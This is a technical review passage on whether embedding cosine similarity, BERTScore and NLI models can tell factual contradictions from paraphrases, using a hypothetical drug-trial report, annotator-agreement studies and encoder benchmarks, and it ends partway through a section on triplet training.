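# Can semantic similarity metrics tell factual contradiction apart from paraphrase and emphasis?

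## Deciding what counts as a factual disagreement

A semantic similarity metric scores how close two texts are in meaning. People who evaluate language models use such metrics to check a summary against its source, compare an answer with a reference answer, and test whether a model answers the same question the same way twice. They usually want to know whether the two texts disagree about the facts. But texts also differ because one rewords the other, leaves something out, or puts the same facts in another order, and a single similarity score combines all these differences.

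Most of the vocabulary for distinguishing these cases comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging what follows from a text. An NLI example is an ordered pair of a premise, which the reader assumes is true, and a hypothesis, which the reader judges based on the premise. The pair is an *entailment* if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is. It is a *contradiction* if the two cannot both be true when they refer to the same thing. It is *neutral* if the premise neither guarantees the hypothesis nor rules it out.

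In practice, people apply these definitions with common sense rather than strict logic. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) presented SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs. For each photo caption they were shown, crowd workers used general knowledge of the world to write one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. In *Finding Contradictions in Text*, de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) defined contradictory sentences as ones that are very unlikely to be true together. They chose this over a stricter definition, under which no possible world makes both sentences true. By the looser definition, "Sally sold a boat to John" contradicts "John sold a boat to Sally", even though each could have sold the other a boat.

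### One source and five variants

Suppose the source is this report of an imaginary drug trial:

> The trial enrolled 1,200 patients. The drug cut deaths by 12%. Thirty patients had serious side effects.

Here are five texts that differ from it, with the label that each pair gets in each direction.

| Variant | Text | Source as premise | Variant as premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Twelve hundred patients joined the trial. The drug lowered mortality by 12%. Serious side effects occurred in 30 patients. | entailment | entailment |
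| Changed number | The trial enrolled 1,200 patients. The drug cut deaths by 21%. Thirty patients had serious side effects. | contradiction | contradiction |
| Omission | The trial enrolled 1,200 patients. The drug cut deaths by 12%. | entailment | neutral |
| Added claim | The source, plus: The trial ran for two years. | neutral | entailment |
| Emphasis change | Thirty patients had serious side effects. The trial enrolled 1,200 patients. The drug cut deaths by 12%. | entailment | entailment |

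The amount of rewriting is a poor guide to these labels. Ranking the variants by lexical overlap, the share of words that two texts have in common, would put the contradiction closer to the source than the faithful paraphrase. The contradiction, which changes a number, keeps 16 of the source's 17 words, while the paraphrase and the omission each keep 11.

The paraphrase and the emphasis change unavoidably get the same pair of labels. Two texts that entail each other are true in exactly the same circumstances, so even a perfectly accurate test of truth conditions cannot distinguish them. This is fine for an evaluator who cares only about facts, since both texts should pass. An evaluator who cares about slant needs another test, because a writer can mislead using only true statements. In real text, a change of emphasis also rarely leaves the truth conditions unchanged. A rewrite that says the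 drug "did cut deaths somewhat" moves the benefit into the background but also drops the 12% figure, so the original entails the rewrite but the rewrite no longer entails the original.

When a text is shortened by omission, the source implies everything in the shortened text, but the shortened text doesn't imply what the source states about side effects. If the two texts are swapped, the omission becomes an added claim. A symmetric measure, which returns the same value in either order, therefore cannot tell a summary that drops a fact from one that introduces a fact. This is a serious limitation because summaries are supposed to drop facts, but an invented fact makes a summary unfaithful, meaning that the source doesn't support everything in it.

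Human judgments show the asymmetry. Lin, Chen and Ding (2024), in *Sentence-Space Metrics (SSM) for the Evaluation of Sentence Comprehension*, asked annotators to rate from 0 to 1 how confidently they could infer one sentence from another. One premise said that making a marker is complicated even with modern computers. Inferring a paraphrase from this premise scored 0.93, and inferring the premise from the paraphrase scored 0.83. For a sentence saying that making a marker is even trickier without computers, the scores were 0.80 and 0.39. Lin and colleagues point out that the similarity score of a standard sentence-representation model cannot show the direction of inference.

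A single score is inadequate even if it is asymmetric. The entailment score they use is near 0 both when two sentences contradict each other and when they are unrelated, so it hides the distinction an evaluator needs. Filling in the table requires a three-way label in each direction. Even then, one label for a whole text can hide errors. For example, a summary that omits the side effects and changes 12% to 21% is labeled only as a contradiction, which hides the omission.

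A source that gives a figure of 1,200 patients entails the claim "more than 1,000 patients." The reverse is neutral, because "more than 1,000" neither entails nor rules out 1,200. Two different figures conflict only if they measure the same quantity. The contradiction detector that de Marneffe and colleagues built wrongly reported a mismatch between a 32% rise in Nike's profit and a 12% rise in its US orders.

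### Whether the texts speak of the same thing

Every label in the table is based on the assumption that both texts describe the same trial. If one text reports that a different drug cut deaths by 21% in a different trial, the two texts don't conflict.

Bowman and colleagues give the example of two reports, one of a boat that sank in the Pacific and one of a boat that sank in the Atlantic. The reports contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, and are neutral otherwise. Annotators who never assume that two sentences describe the same event will find contradictions only between universal statements, but if they always assume it, a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court contradicts a sentence about somebody's lunch. SNLI avoids these problems by tying both sentences to a single photo.

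De Marneffe and colleagues assume that matching noun phrases refer to the same thing unless there is clear evidence otherwise, and for events they also consider how common the event is. A report that Kennedy was murdered in Texas contradicts one that he was murdered in Washington, because there was only one murder. But two reports of Iraqi soldiers dying in convoy attacks in different places on different days probably describe separate attacks. De Marneffe and colleagues also count conflicts within reported speech as contradictions. If one text reports the sponsor saying that the drug cut deaths by 12% and another reports a regulator saying 5%, both texts can be accurate, but they would still mark the pair as contradictory. An evaluator has to decide whether a metric should do the same.

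Two summaries of one document can be assumed to refer to the same things, but a text and a search result often can't. In *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) matched factual claims with sentences from Wikipedia pages about other subjects, and kept a sample of the pairs that an NLI model had labelled entailment or contradiction. They judged these 1,143 pairs by hand and found 905 neutral, 66 contradictory and 37 entailed. In the remaining 135, the label depended on an unclear reference. One of these pairs matched a claim that Sabbir Khan made his debut as a director in 2001 with a sentence in which "he" made his debut in 2009.

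### How far people agree on the labels

When a researcher reports that a metric is 85% accurate, they mean it matched 85% of a set of human labels, and people do not always agree on those labels.

Early measurements of annotator agreement looked good. Bowman and colleagues had five labels for each of about 57,000 SNLI pairs. All five matched on 58% of the pairs, and only 2% had no majority. Agreement corrected for chance (kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect) was highest for contradiction, at 0.77, and lowest for neutral, at 0.60. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) extended the method beyond photo captions in a corpus called MNLI, described in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They expected the boat problem to cause trouble there and were surprised to find that agreement was nearly identical to SNLI's.

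The majority label for a pair can change when more people label it. For the ChaosNLI dataset, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 SNLI and MNLI pairs on which only three of the five original labels had matched. The majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. In one pair, the premise describes men at a bar and a blonde woman with "a fabulous face and figure", and the hypothesis says that the men did not appreciate her figure. Of the 100 new labels, 56 were contradiction and 44 were neutral. These rates of change do not carry over to ordinary text, because the pairs were chosen for being contested. The changed labels make up about 4% of the full SNLI development set and 5% of the MNLI one, and the true shares could be higher because the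 remaining pairs were not relabelled.

It is harder to tell how much of this disagreement is between neutral and contradiction. Chen and colleagues correlated the vote counts in ChaosNLI. On the SNLI pairs, votes for neutral and for contradiction were almost uncorrelated (−0.08), while each was strongly negatively correlated with votes for entailment (−0.63 and −0.73). They conclude that people split most often between neutral and contradiction. The MNLI pairs show the same pattern with a smaller gap. These correlations are indirect evidence and don't give a rate of disagreement, because the three counts always add up to 100 and the correlations partly reflect how much each label's count varies.

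Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tried to separate mistakes from real differences in interpretation. Four annotators labelled 500 of the contested MNLI pairs and explained each label. A month or more later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. Initially, 212 pairs had a contradiction label from at least one annotator. On 53 of those pairs, or a quarter, nobody who had chosen contradiction stood by it. Annotators abandoned only 23 of 403 neutral labels. Contradiction labels on contested pairs are therefore less reliable than neutral ones, and a metric that fails to detect a labelled contradiction may be right. Mistakes did not explain all the disagreement, since the average pair still had 1.5 labels after the annotators had withdrawn their own errors.

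*Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) lists ten causes that help explain the remaining disagreement. One is uncertain reference. In the paper's example, the premise is that Jahangir's wife put up a building for her father, who served as Mughal Prime Minister, and the hypothesis is that Jahangir held that office. Of 100 people, 31 chose contradiction, 45 neutral and 24 entailment. Another cause is implicature, where a text suggests something without stating it. Given a premise that a shop sells "some of the most authentic" papyrus in Egypt, three of the five original annotators chose contradiction for the claim that authentic papyrus is available only there, and two chose neutral.

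Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, found that negation, quantifiers and similar features explain only a few percent of the variation in how much annotators disagree across ChaosNLI pairs. The annotators themselves matter more. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analysed the VariErr labels and traced much of the disagreement to stable habits of individual annotators. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) collected five new labels for each of 225 SNLI pairs originally labelled neutral, and all five agreed on only 105 pairs. Average confidence was still 4.67 out of 6 on the pairs that split three to two, against 5.39 on the unanimous ones, which suggests that annotators who disagreed weren't just guessing.

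Disagreement among annotators limits how accurate a metric can appear. Nie and colleagues had a new panel label a sample of the contested pairs, again with 100 votes each. Its majority matched that of the first large panel on 94% of the SNLI pairs and 86% of the MNLI pairs, but matched the original labels on only 77.5% and 66%. A flawless detector would presumably have scored just as low against those labels, so a gap of a few points between two metrics means little on such pairs. Annotators are much less likely to disagree about an edit that changes 12% to 21%, which is a good reason to test metrics on minimal pairs, texts that differ in one controlled edit.

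### Scoring a detector

Suppose a detector gives a conflict score to seven summaries of the trial. Three contain a changed number and score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The other four are accurate and score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random contradictory summary scores above a random accurate one. Three contradictory summaries and four accurate ones make 12 pairs. The contradictory summary at 0.9 scores above all four accurate ones, the one at 0.6 scores above three, and the one at 0.3 scores above two, so the AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that accurate summaries tend to score as more conflicting than contradictory ones.

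Balanced accuracy requires a cut-off. If the evaluator flags every summary that scores above 0.5, the detector catches two of the three contradictory summaries (67%) and clears three of the four accurate ones (75%). Balanced accuracy is the average of these two rates, 71%. Averaging matters when contradictions are rare. If five of 100 pairs are contradictions, a detector that never flags anything is 95% accurate but has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

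When contradictions are rare, AUROC and balanced accuracy can both be high even though most contradiction flags are wrong. Chen and colleagues trained a language model on five NLI datasets and ran it on their 1,143 pairs. Its AUROC for contradiction was 0.91, and it found 61 of the 66 real contradictions. Its balanced accuracy works out to about 81%. But only 16% of its contradiction flags were correct, because it also flagged about 326 of the 1,077 other pairs. The pairs were deliberately hard, but contradictions are normally rare.

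### The instruments

The available instruments, roughly in the order in which someone would try them, are these:

- Embedding similarity: a model represents each text as a list of numbers (an embedding), and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way.
- Embeddings trained on changed facts: the same calculation, with a model whose training pushed texts with altered facts apart.
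- NLI models: classifiers that read an ordered pair of texts and label it as entailment, neutral or contradiction.
- Claim-extraction pipelines: systems that split texts into short statements, check each one and combine the verdicts.
- LLM judges: large language models that read both texts and follow a prompt asking for a verdict or a grade, such as the similarity score from 0 to 100 that Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, requested for pairs of nearly identical documents.

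## Comparing texts by embedding similarity

An embedding holds a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, and comparing two embeddings takes one short calculation. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) points out that what a model treats as similar depends entirely on what its developers trained it to do. Most developers train their models to give similar embeddings to texts about the same subject, which includes a report and a text that contradicts it.

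### How a model makes and compares embeddings

The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a vector, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow. It then adjusts each token's vector according to the tokens around it, so that "bank" gets a different vector in "river bank" than in "bank loan". Pooling then reduces these vectors to one. Mean pooling averages them, while CLS pooling keeps only the vector of a special token at the start of the text, which the model has adjusted according to all the other tokens.

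Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, gives the standard formula for the cosine of the angle θ between two embeddings x and y:

cos θ = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ) / (‖x‖ · ‖y‖)

Here ‖x‖ is the length of x, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the numerator is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The score depends only on the vectors' directions, and it is 0 when they are at right angles. Swapping x and y doesn't change the score, so cosine similarity is symmetric and has the limitation of symmetric measures.

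Developers teach the model where to place texts by contrastive training. They collect pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, and feed them to the model in batches. In a common version, the model incurs this penalty for each text a with partner p:

−log [ exp(cos(a, p)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(a, pⱼ)/τ) ]

The sum runs over the partners of all the texts in the batch, and τ is a small constant. The penalty shrinks as a moves towards its own partner and away from the partners of the other texts. Most of the other texts in a batch are about other subjects, so sorting texts by topic is enough to make the penalty small. A question about a drug trial only has to be closer to a passage about that trial than to passages about volcanoes or tax law. Also recording whether the drug cut deaths by 12% or 21% would barely reduce the penalty further.

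### Why a changed fact barely moves the vector

To make the arithmetic visible, suppose a deliberately crude encoder gives every distinct word its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and averages the vectors of the words in a text. The cosines for the drug-trial report and its five variants are as follows.

| Variant | Cosine with the source |
|---|---|
| Emphasis change | 1.00 |
| Changed number | 0.95 |
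| Added claim | 0.91 |
| Omission | 0.85 |
| Paraphrase | 0.68 |

The ranking follows lexical overlap, so the contradiction is again closer to the source than the faithful paraphrase is. Reordering the sentences has no effect because an average does not depend on order.

Real encoders do better than this on paraphrases because they give "deaths" and "mortality" similar vectors, which raises the paraphrase's score. But they learn those vectors from the contexts in which words appear, and opposites and different percentages also appear in similar contexts, so the contradiction's score rises too.

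Averaging is only part of the problem. Jina AI, a company that develops embedding models, compared "Berlin is the capital of Germany" with the same words scrambled. Its own model, which uses mean pooling, and a model that uses CLS pooling both gave a cosine of 0.930. In another of its tests, a search for flights from Berlin to Amsterdam had a cosine of 0.988 with a search for flights in the opposite direction. A model with ten times as many parameters was only slightly more sensitive to word order. The company suspects that models learn sentence structure in their initial training on text and then lose some of it in contrastive training.

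There is also a theoretical reason to expect embeddings to miss some changes in meaning. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (Ralev, Baral and colleagues, 2026) adapts a proof about models that embed images and text together. If a text's vector has to stay close to the vector of each thing it mentions, its best position is roughly the sum of those vectors. A sum is the same in any order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" end up in nearly the same place. The proof concerns an idealized encoder, but the predicted trade-off also appeared when the researchers trained real encoders to push away near-miss sentences, with a negation or swapped roles. A standard measure of search quality fell by 8 to 9% on three small models and by 40% on a medium-sized one. A developer who wants a good search engine therefore has a reason to leave such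 sentences out of training.

Embeddings handle numbers especially poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" and gave each two candidate answers that differed only in a number, in this case a 20% stake and a 5% stake. An encoder passes an item if it places the right answer closer to the question than the wrong one. Thirteen encoders averaged 54%, where guessing gives 50%. Encoders built from large language models averaged 56%, compared with 51% for older designs. On four-digit integers, the overall average was at chance. The task is harder than detecting a changed number, because the encoder must also capture that 20 is over 15 and 5 is not, but an encoder that represented numbers sensibly should still have scored higher.

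In the crude encoder, changing one word also affects the similarity less as the text gets longer. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compares how far a negation and a harmless alteration each move a sentence's embedding, and reports the same tendency in real encoders. Some encoders separated the two cleanly on short sentences, but the separation weakened as sentences got longer. If an evaluator embeds whole documents, a single wrong figure will therefore probably have almost no effect on the similarity score.

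### What the geometry rules out

Although contradictions score so high, a suspiciously high cosine cannot, for geometric reasons, serve as a general warning of contradiction.

If two vectors are both close to a third, they cannot be far from each other, because the angle between them is at most the sum of the other two angles. Schubert turns this into an inequality for cosines, and shows that no tighter one is possible:

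cos(x, y) ≥ cos(x, z) · cos(z, y) − √[(1 − cos²(x, z)) · (1 − cos²(z, y))]

Suppose that a paraphrase of the trial report and the version with the changed number both have a cosine of 0.95 with the report. Each then lies 18.2° from the report, so they are at most 36.4° apart and their cosine with each other is at least 0.805. If both cosines with the report were 0.99, the minimum would be 0.96.

If a developer trained an encoder to give contradictory texts a cosine of 0.95, the version that says 21% and any rewording of it would both have that cosine with the report, because both contradict it. The two versions would then have a cosine of at least 0.805 with each other, although they agree completely. Two texts that are this close to a third must be close to each other, but two texts that contradict a third may agree or conflict. Every text also has a cosine of 1 with itself, so the highest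 possible score always belongs to a pair that agrees.

An encoder could in principle give contradictions a low cosine similarity, but unrelated texts also have low cosines. To distinguish the two, it would have to score contradictions in a separate range, below paraphrases and above unrelated texts. Omissions and loose paraphrases would probably fall in that range too.

### BERTScore, the token-level version

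BERTScore compares the vectors that the language model BERT gives individual tokens, without pooling them. It matches each token in the candidate text to the reference token whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to its own. Precision is the average of these similarities. Recall is the same average when each reference token is matched to a candidate token instead, and the usual score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

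Reporting precision and recall separately helps show which text lacks content that the other has. If a summary drops the sentence about side effects, its remaining words still have good matches in the source, so precision stays high. The source's words about side effects no longer do, so recall falls. Separating the scores doesn't help detect contradictions, though. In the version with the changed number, "21%" is matched with "12%". If that match has a cosine of 0.9 and the other 16 words match perfectly, precision is 16.9/17, or 0.994.

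*BERTScore* (2019), the paper that introduced the metric, reports that it handles synonyms and changes of word order well but has difficulty detecting factual errors. It also failed to match "5ft 11in" with "1.80 metres", though they are the same height. *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (2021) describes a translation that turned "happiness" into "anger" and still scored 0.85. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) reviews earlier tests in which scores fell for other kinds of alteration but stayed relatively high for negated sentences. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022), changing "seven" coworkers to "eight" raised the score by 0.28%. That example comes from a deliberate search for edits that BERTScore misses, so it doesn't show how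 common such failures are.

Ralev and colleagues tested MaxSim, a close relative of BERTScore that search engines use, on sentences altered by a negation, swapped roles or a reversed spatial relation. MaxSim ranked search results well but scored the altered sentences as almost identical to the originals. Comparing token by token evidently does not fix the problem if the method only uses each token's best match.

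### Test suites from 2022 to 2025

By the early 2020s, researchers had begun testing encoders on sentences with small, controlled edits. The results looked very poor for some encoders and quite good for others.

Vahtola, Creutz and Tiedemann (2022) tested 114 encoders on SemAntoNeg in *It Is Not Easy To Detect Paraphrases*. Each test item has a sentence, such as "I'm guilty", and three candidates: "I'm innocent", "I'm not guilty" and "I'm not innocent". The encoder passes if it places "I'm not innocent", the only paraphrase, closest to the original. Guessing would score 33.3%. The most downloaded encoder in a popular library, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, scored 1.9%, which means it almost always placed a sentence with the opposite meaning closest. An encoder trained on NLI data scored 93.6%. The test covers only "not" plus an adjective, and the right answer always differs from the original by two edits,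 while each wrong answer differs by one.

The HEROS dataset offers a fairer comparison. In *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*, Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023) took 1,000 sentences from Reddit comments and made six altered versions of each, including one with a synonym, one with an antonym and two with a negation. They ran 60 encoders and rescaled the cosine similarities to make the models comparable. The encoders' behaviour depended mostly on their training data. Two encoders built on the same base model, mpnet, gave the synonym versions an average similarity of 0.934. For versions with a negated main verb, the encoder trained on questions and answers averaged 0.947, and the one trained on paraphrase data averaged 0.707. Chiang and colleagues attribute the difference to NLI examples in the paraphrase data, which train the encoder to give contradictory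 sentences lower similarity. Training on questions and answers does not do this, because a negated answer is still an answer to the question.

General-purpose encoders were again insensitive to negation. Their developers had trained them on 1.17 billion pairs of texts, only 0.24% of which came from NLI datasets. The most extreme result came from averaging older word vectors, which gave negated sentences a similarity of 0.988 and synonym versions only 0.861. This is as expected, since a negation leaves nearly all the words in place, while a synonym replaces one.

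Comparing synonyms with antonyms removes that advantage, since both edits replace a single word. All 60 encoders, including the averaged word vectors, gave the synonym version a higher average similarity than the antonym version, though the gap was often small.

In *ALIGN-SIM*, Mahajan, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested 13 encoders against five requirements, and none met them all. One requirement was that a paraphrase should be closer to the original sentence than a version with one word replaced by its antonym. For the five older encoders, the antonym version was usually closer, with most differences in similarity between 0 and 0.3. Of the eight encoders that used the internal states of large language models, only LLaMA-2 distinguished the two to some extent. As in SemAntoNeg, the paraphrase usually changed more of the wording than the contradiction did.

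*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025), a fourth study, shows how much this matters. The researchers converted sentences into graphs of who does what to whom, edited the graphs and generated new sentences from them. They kept only the pairs of original and altered sentences that an NLI model labelled a contradiction with over 90% confidence. Two people checked 200 of these pairs and agreed that the meaning had changed in at least 98% of them. The 29 encoders tested had to place a true paraphrase closer to the original than the altered sentence.

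Li and colleagues ran this test on two collections of paraphrases. The paraphrases in the first, PAWS, reuse most of the original's words (an average word-overlap similarity of 0.9). Those in the second, written by ChatGPT, reuse far fewer (0.4). On a score that combines AUROC with the share of cases ranked correctly, the median encoder got 0.92 on PAWS and 0.57 on the ChatGPT paraphrases. Every encoder did worse on the second collection. LaBSE fell from 0.97 to 0.54, and even the best, sentence-t5-large, fell from 0.95 to 0.80. The collections contain different sentences, so wording may not explain the whole drop. But both used the same types of alteration, and the main difference was how much the accurate paraphrases changed the original wording.

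Results also varied by type of edit. Encoders placed the altered sentence at least as close to the original as the paraphrase in 31% of cases with an antonym, 29% with a negation, 21% with swapped roles and 10% with a deleted detail. The NLI filter had kept only deletions that produced a contradiction, so the 10% figure is weak evidence about ordinary omissions.

### Separating wording from meaning

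*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, August 2026) studies this problem of wording in the "gates" of AI agent software, which are components that embed two texts, compute their cosine similarity and make a decision at a fixed cut-off. One popular framework uses a cut-off of 0.80 to decide whether an answer matches a reference answer. Another treats documents as duplicates at 0.95. Other gates decide whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing, or whether a stored answer will do for a new question.

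To reverse a statement, a writer usually inserts or swaps a word and keeps the rest, but to restate it faithfully, the writer replaces most of the words. Frias measured word overlap as the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number that occur in either. Natural reversals had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and full restatements about 0.06. In a test set written in the natural way, the pairs that disagree are therefore also the pairs with similar wording. An encoder that responded only to wording would score the reversals as closer to the original than the restatements, and the tester would conclude that the encoder had reversed the meaning.

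To separate the two, Frias crossed them in a 2 × 2 design, with the same original sentence in all four cells. For the sentence "The drug cut deaths by 12%", the cells might look like this:

| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | The drug reduced deaths by 12%. | Among people who took the medicine, mortality fell 12 percent. |
| Opposite meaning | The drug raised deaths by 12%. | Among people who took the medicine, mortality rose 12 percent. |

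The test set had ten original sentences for each of two tasks: telling whether two hypotheses are the same, and telling whether a rewritten instruction still contains its constraint. This gave ten pairs per cell and 80 pairs in total. Frias matched word overlap within each row without using any encoder, then ran nine configurations of seven encoders on both tasks, giving 18 results.

For AUROC, the pairs with the same meaning are the positive cases, which should have the higher cosines. The naive comparison sets closely worded reversals (bottom left of the table) against distantly worded restatements (top right). Its AUROC was exactly 0.000 in 13 of the 18 results, meaning that every reversal scored higher than every faithful restatement, and was at most 0.040 in the rest. The balanced comparison holds wording fixed by comparing closely worded pairs only with each other, and distantly worded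 pairs likewise. On the same encoders, its AUROCs ranged from 0.440 to 0.815, with a median of about 0.73.

A check confirmed that the encoders were responding to wording. When Frias held meaning fixed and tested whether cosine similarity could distinguish close wording from distant wording, AUROC was between 0.975 and 1.000 for every configuration. These values were high partly because the study had set the two levels of overlap far apart. With a much narrower gap, AUROC fell to between 0.62 and 0.93.

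Embeddings did best when reversals and paraphrases both kept about 72% overlap with the original. The two strongest encoders, bge and mxbai, told them apart with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90. Frias also found that reversals moved the embedding less than restatements in all 180 comparisons when wording was not matched, but more in 29 of 36 when it was.

Choosing the wrong two cells can produce the naive pattern, but it had also appeared in test sets from the same project that predated the balanced one. Cosine similarity had an AUROC of 0.000 on a set with eight pairs of each kind, and 0.267 on another with 30 changed instructions and ten faithful ones. The pattern also misled the researchers, who briefly made an early version of the finding about the 180 comparisons a headline claim, until a review showed that the reversals and restatements differed in wording.

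### What happens at a fixed cut-off

An AUROC of 0.90 means only that an encoder ranks pairs well when the wording is matched. A gate also needs a cut-off, and the best cut-off depended heavily on the wording. It differed between close and distant pairs by 0.11 to 0.56 in cosine similarity (median 0.26). A gate cannot select the right cut-off from the cosine alone.

Frias tested five cut-offs from existing software or vendors' recommendations: 0.30, 0.40, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95. Across 90 combinations of configuration, cut-off and task, balanced accuracy never exceeded 0.700, and the median was 0.525, barely above chance. On the same test set, the answer-matching component accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the encoder.

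One system in actual use was supposed to detect changes in meaning by flagging any rewritten instruction whose cosine similarity to the original fell below 0.60. Frias tested it on 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it flagged none of them, because the lowest cosine was 0.832. One of these rewrites changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for participants with chest tightness, and it scored 0.961. The system also passed all 15 faithful rewrites, so it approved every rewrite in the test.

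Even with the best cut-off, which Frias chose using the test data, balanced accuracy was at most 0.573. The worst results were for edits that weakened an obligation from "must" to "should", with AUROCs of 0.000 and 0.125 on the two sets of rewrites, and for changed quantities (0.160 and 0.067). Negation, which is usually blamed, was much nearer to chance at 0.433 and 0.442, as was deleting a constraint, at 0.480 and 0.467. The result on quantities is the most worrying for checking reports with many figures.

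Frias then tested some obvious repairs on two sets of rewrites. One came from the project, and a separate session had written the other without access to the project's texts or code.

With mxbai as its encoder, one of the two that had done best in the balanced test, the gate scored 0.485 on the project's own set and 0.433 on the separate one. A second repair, which Frias had predicted would work, had the gate use word overlap as well as the cosine. It scored 0.750 on the project's set but only 0.533 on the separate one. A correction fitted to one writer's habits can easily fail on another's, and the relation between wording and meaning differed between the two sets. Faithful rewrites had overlaps with their originals of 0.11 to 0.50 in the project's set and 0.06 to 0.79 in the separate one.

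The third repair replaced cosine similarity with an NLI model. Its AUROC was 0.831 on the project's set and 0.533 on the separate one. This is weak evidence against NLI models in general, because it comes from one model and 40 short instructions, only ten of them faithful, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.533 runs from 0.36 to 0.71. It does show that a good score on a project's own texts may not hold for texts by a different author.

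The rest of the study is small too, with only ten pairs per cell, so most of the confidence intervals for individual encoders at one level of wording include chance. For bge's 0.90, the interval runs from 0.73 to 1.00. A single annotator labelled the pairs, and a single AI model generated the texts, which are mostly short software and clinical instructions. Frias tested only one deployed system from end to end. The exact figures could easily change in a larger study. The effect of wording is better supported, because it is so large and is consistent with the drop that Li and colleagues found across 29 encoders and more than 13,000 examples.

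### How much meaning the vectors carry

These findings could mean that embeddings record topic and wording but not whether two texts say the same thing. They could also mean that embeddings do record changed facts, but that larger differences in wording obscure them in the cosine similarity.

Deng (2026), in *Computation Over Geometry*, makes the best case for the first reading. The study used PAWS, which also contains pairs that share nearly all their words but differ in meaning, often because two words are swapped. Deng matched word overlap between the paraphrases and non-paraphrases and tested 19 encoders on 900 English pairs. Typical encoders reached AUROCs of only 0.55 to 0.65, and the best reached 0.70. Deng also had language models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters process both sentences together, and a simple classifier applied to their internal states reached 0.90 to 0.96. The same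 kind of classifier stayed near chance when it was given vectors from separate runs on each sentence.

The two studies used different edits, which may explain why Frias's 0.79 to 0.90 looks inconsistent with this. Swapping two words leaves the same set of words in the sentence, which is the hardest case for any embedding that resembles an average of word vectors. A reversal such as "administer" for "withhold" introduces a new word, which the vector can reflect. HEROS fits this explanation, since all 60 encoders gave antonyms a lower average similarity than synonyms. *MOLDCAST* (2026) fits it too, since plain cosine ranked the contradiction above the paraphrase for only 1.2% of queries in a test set of machine-reworded Wikipedia edits.

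Embeddings also seem to encode negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined a model that embeds images and captions together. Adding "not" to a caption shifted its embedding by 31% of the vector's length, in a fairly consistent direction across different objects. The model had encoded the negation, but the similarity score did not reflect it. This is consistent with Deng's results, in which a more flexible classifier that compared the two sentences' separate token vectors reached 0.68 to 0.87 after training on 49,000 labelled examples. Deng therefore claims only that the information is hard to extract, not that it is absent.

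The second reading therefore looks closer to the truth, at least for edits that introduce a different word. But it doesn't much help someone who has only a cosine score and a cut-off, because how well the score works depends on how the texts were written. If one system wrote all the summaries and reworded its sources to about the same degree each time, a strong encoder might rank the accurate ones somewhat higher. If some texts are lightly edited copies and others are full rewrites, the copies will score higher whether or not they are accurate.

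Frias recommends treating a cosine cut-off as a test of surface form, and first checking any encoder on text pairs that cover each combination of similar or different wording with the same or different meaning, preferably pairs written by someone outside the project. Cosine is still useful before fact-checking, because an encoder can search thousands of passages for the few that concern the same trial, and a slower method can then decide whether they agree.

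## Using embeddings trained to register changed facts

Standard contrastive training does little to make an embedding model record whether a drug cut deaths by 12% or 21%. The obvious remedy is to train the model on texts that differ only in such details. Some researchers retrain the embeddings and still compare them by cosine similarity, while others keep the cosine score unchanged and add a second score designed to rise when facts conflict.

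### Training on triplets

The most direct method uses triplets of texts. The anchor is an ordinary passage, the positive is a rewrite that keeps all its facts, and the negative is a near-copy with one fact altered. For the drug-trial report, the paraphrase could be the positive and the version with the changed number could be the negative. The model embeds all three texts, and the training program computes the cosine similarity between the anchor and each of the other two. If the altered copy is closer, the penalty is large, and the program adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce it. The program repeats this over thousands of triplets.

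Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, used this penalty for an anchor A with rewrite P:

−log [ exp(cos(A, P)/τ) / Σ_D exp(cos(A, D)/τ) ]

This is the standard contrastive penalty with more texts in the sum. D runs over the rewrites and altered copies of every triplet in the batch, including A's own altered copy. Before training, altered copies had an average cosine of 0.992 with their anchors, and rewrites had 0.827. With Adeola's τ of 0.05, the altered copy's term in the sum is about 27 times the rewrite's, while a text on another subject with a cosine of 0.3 adds almost nothing, so sorting texts by topic no longer makes the penalty small.

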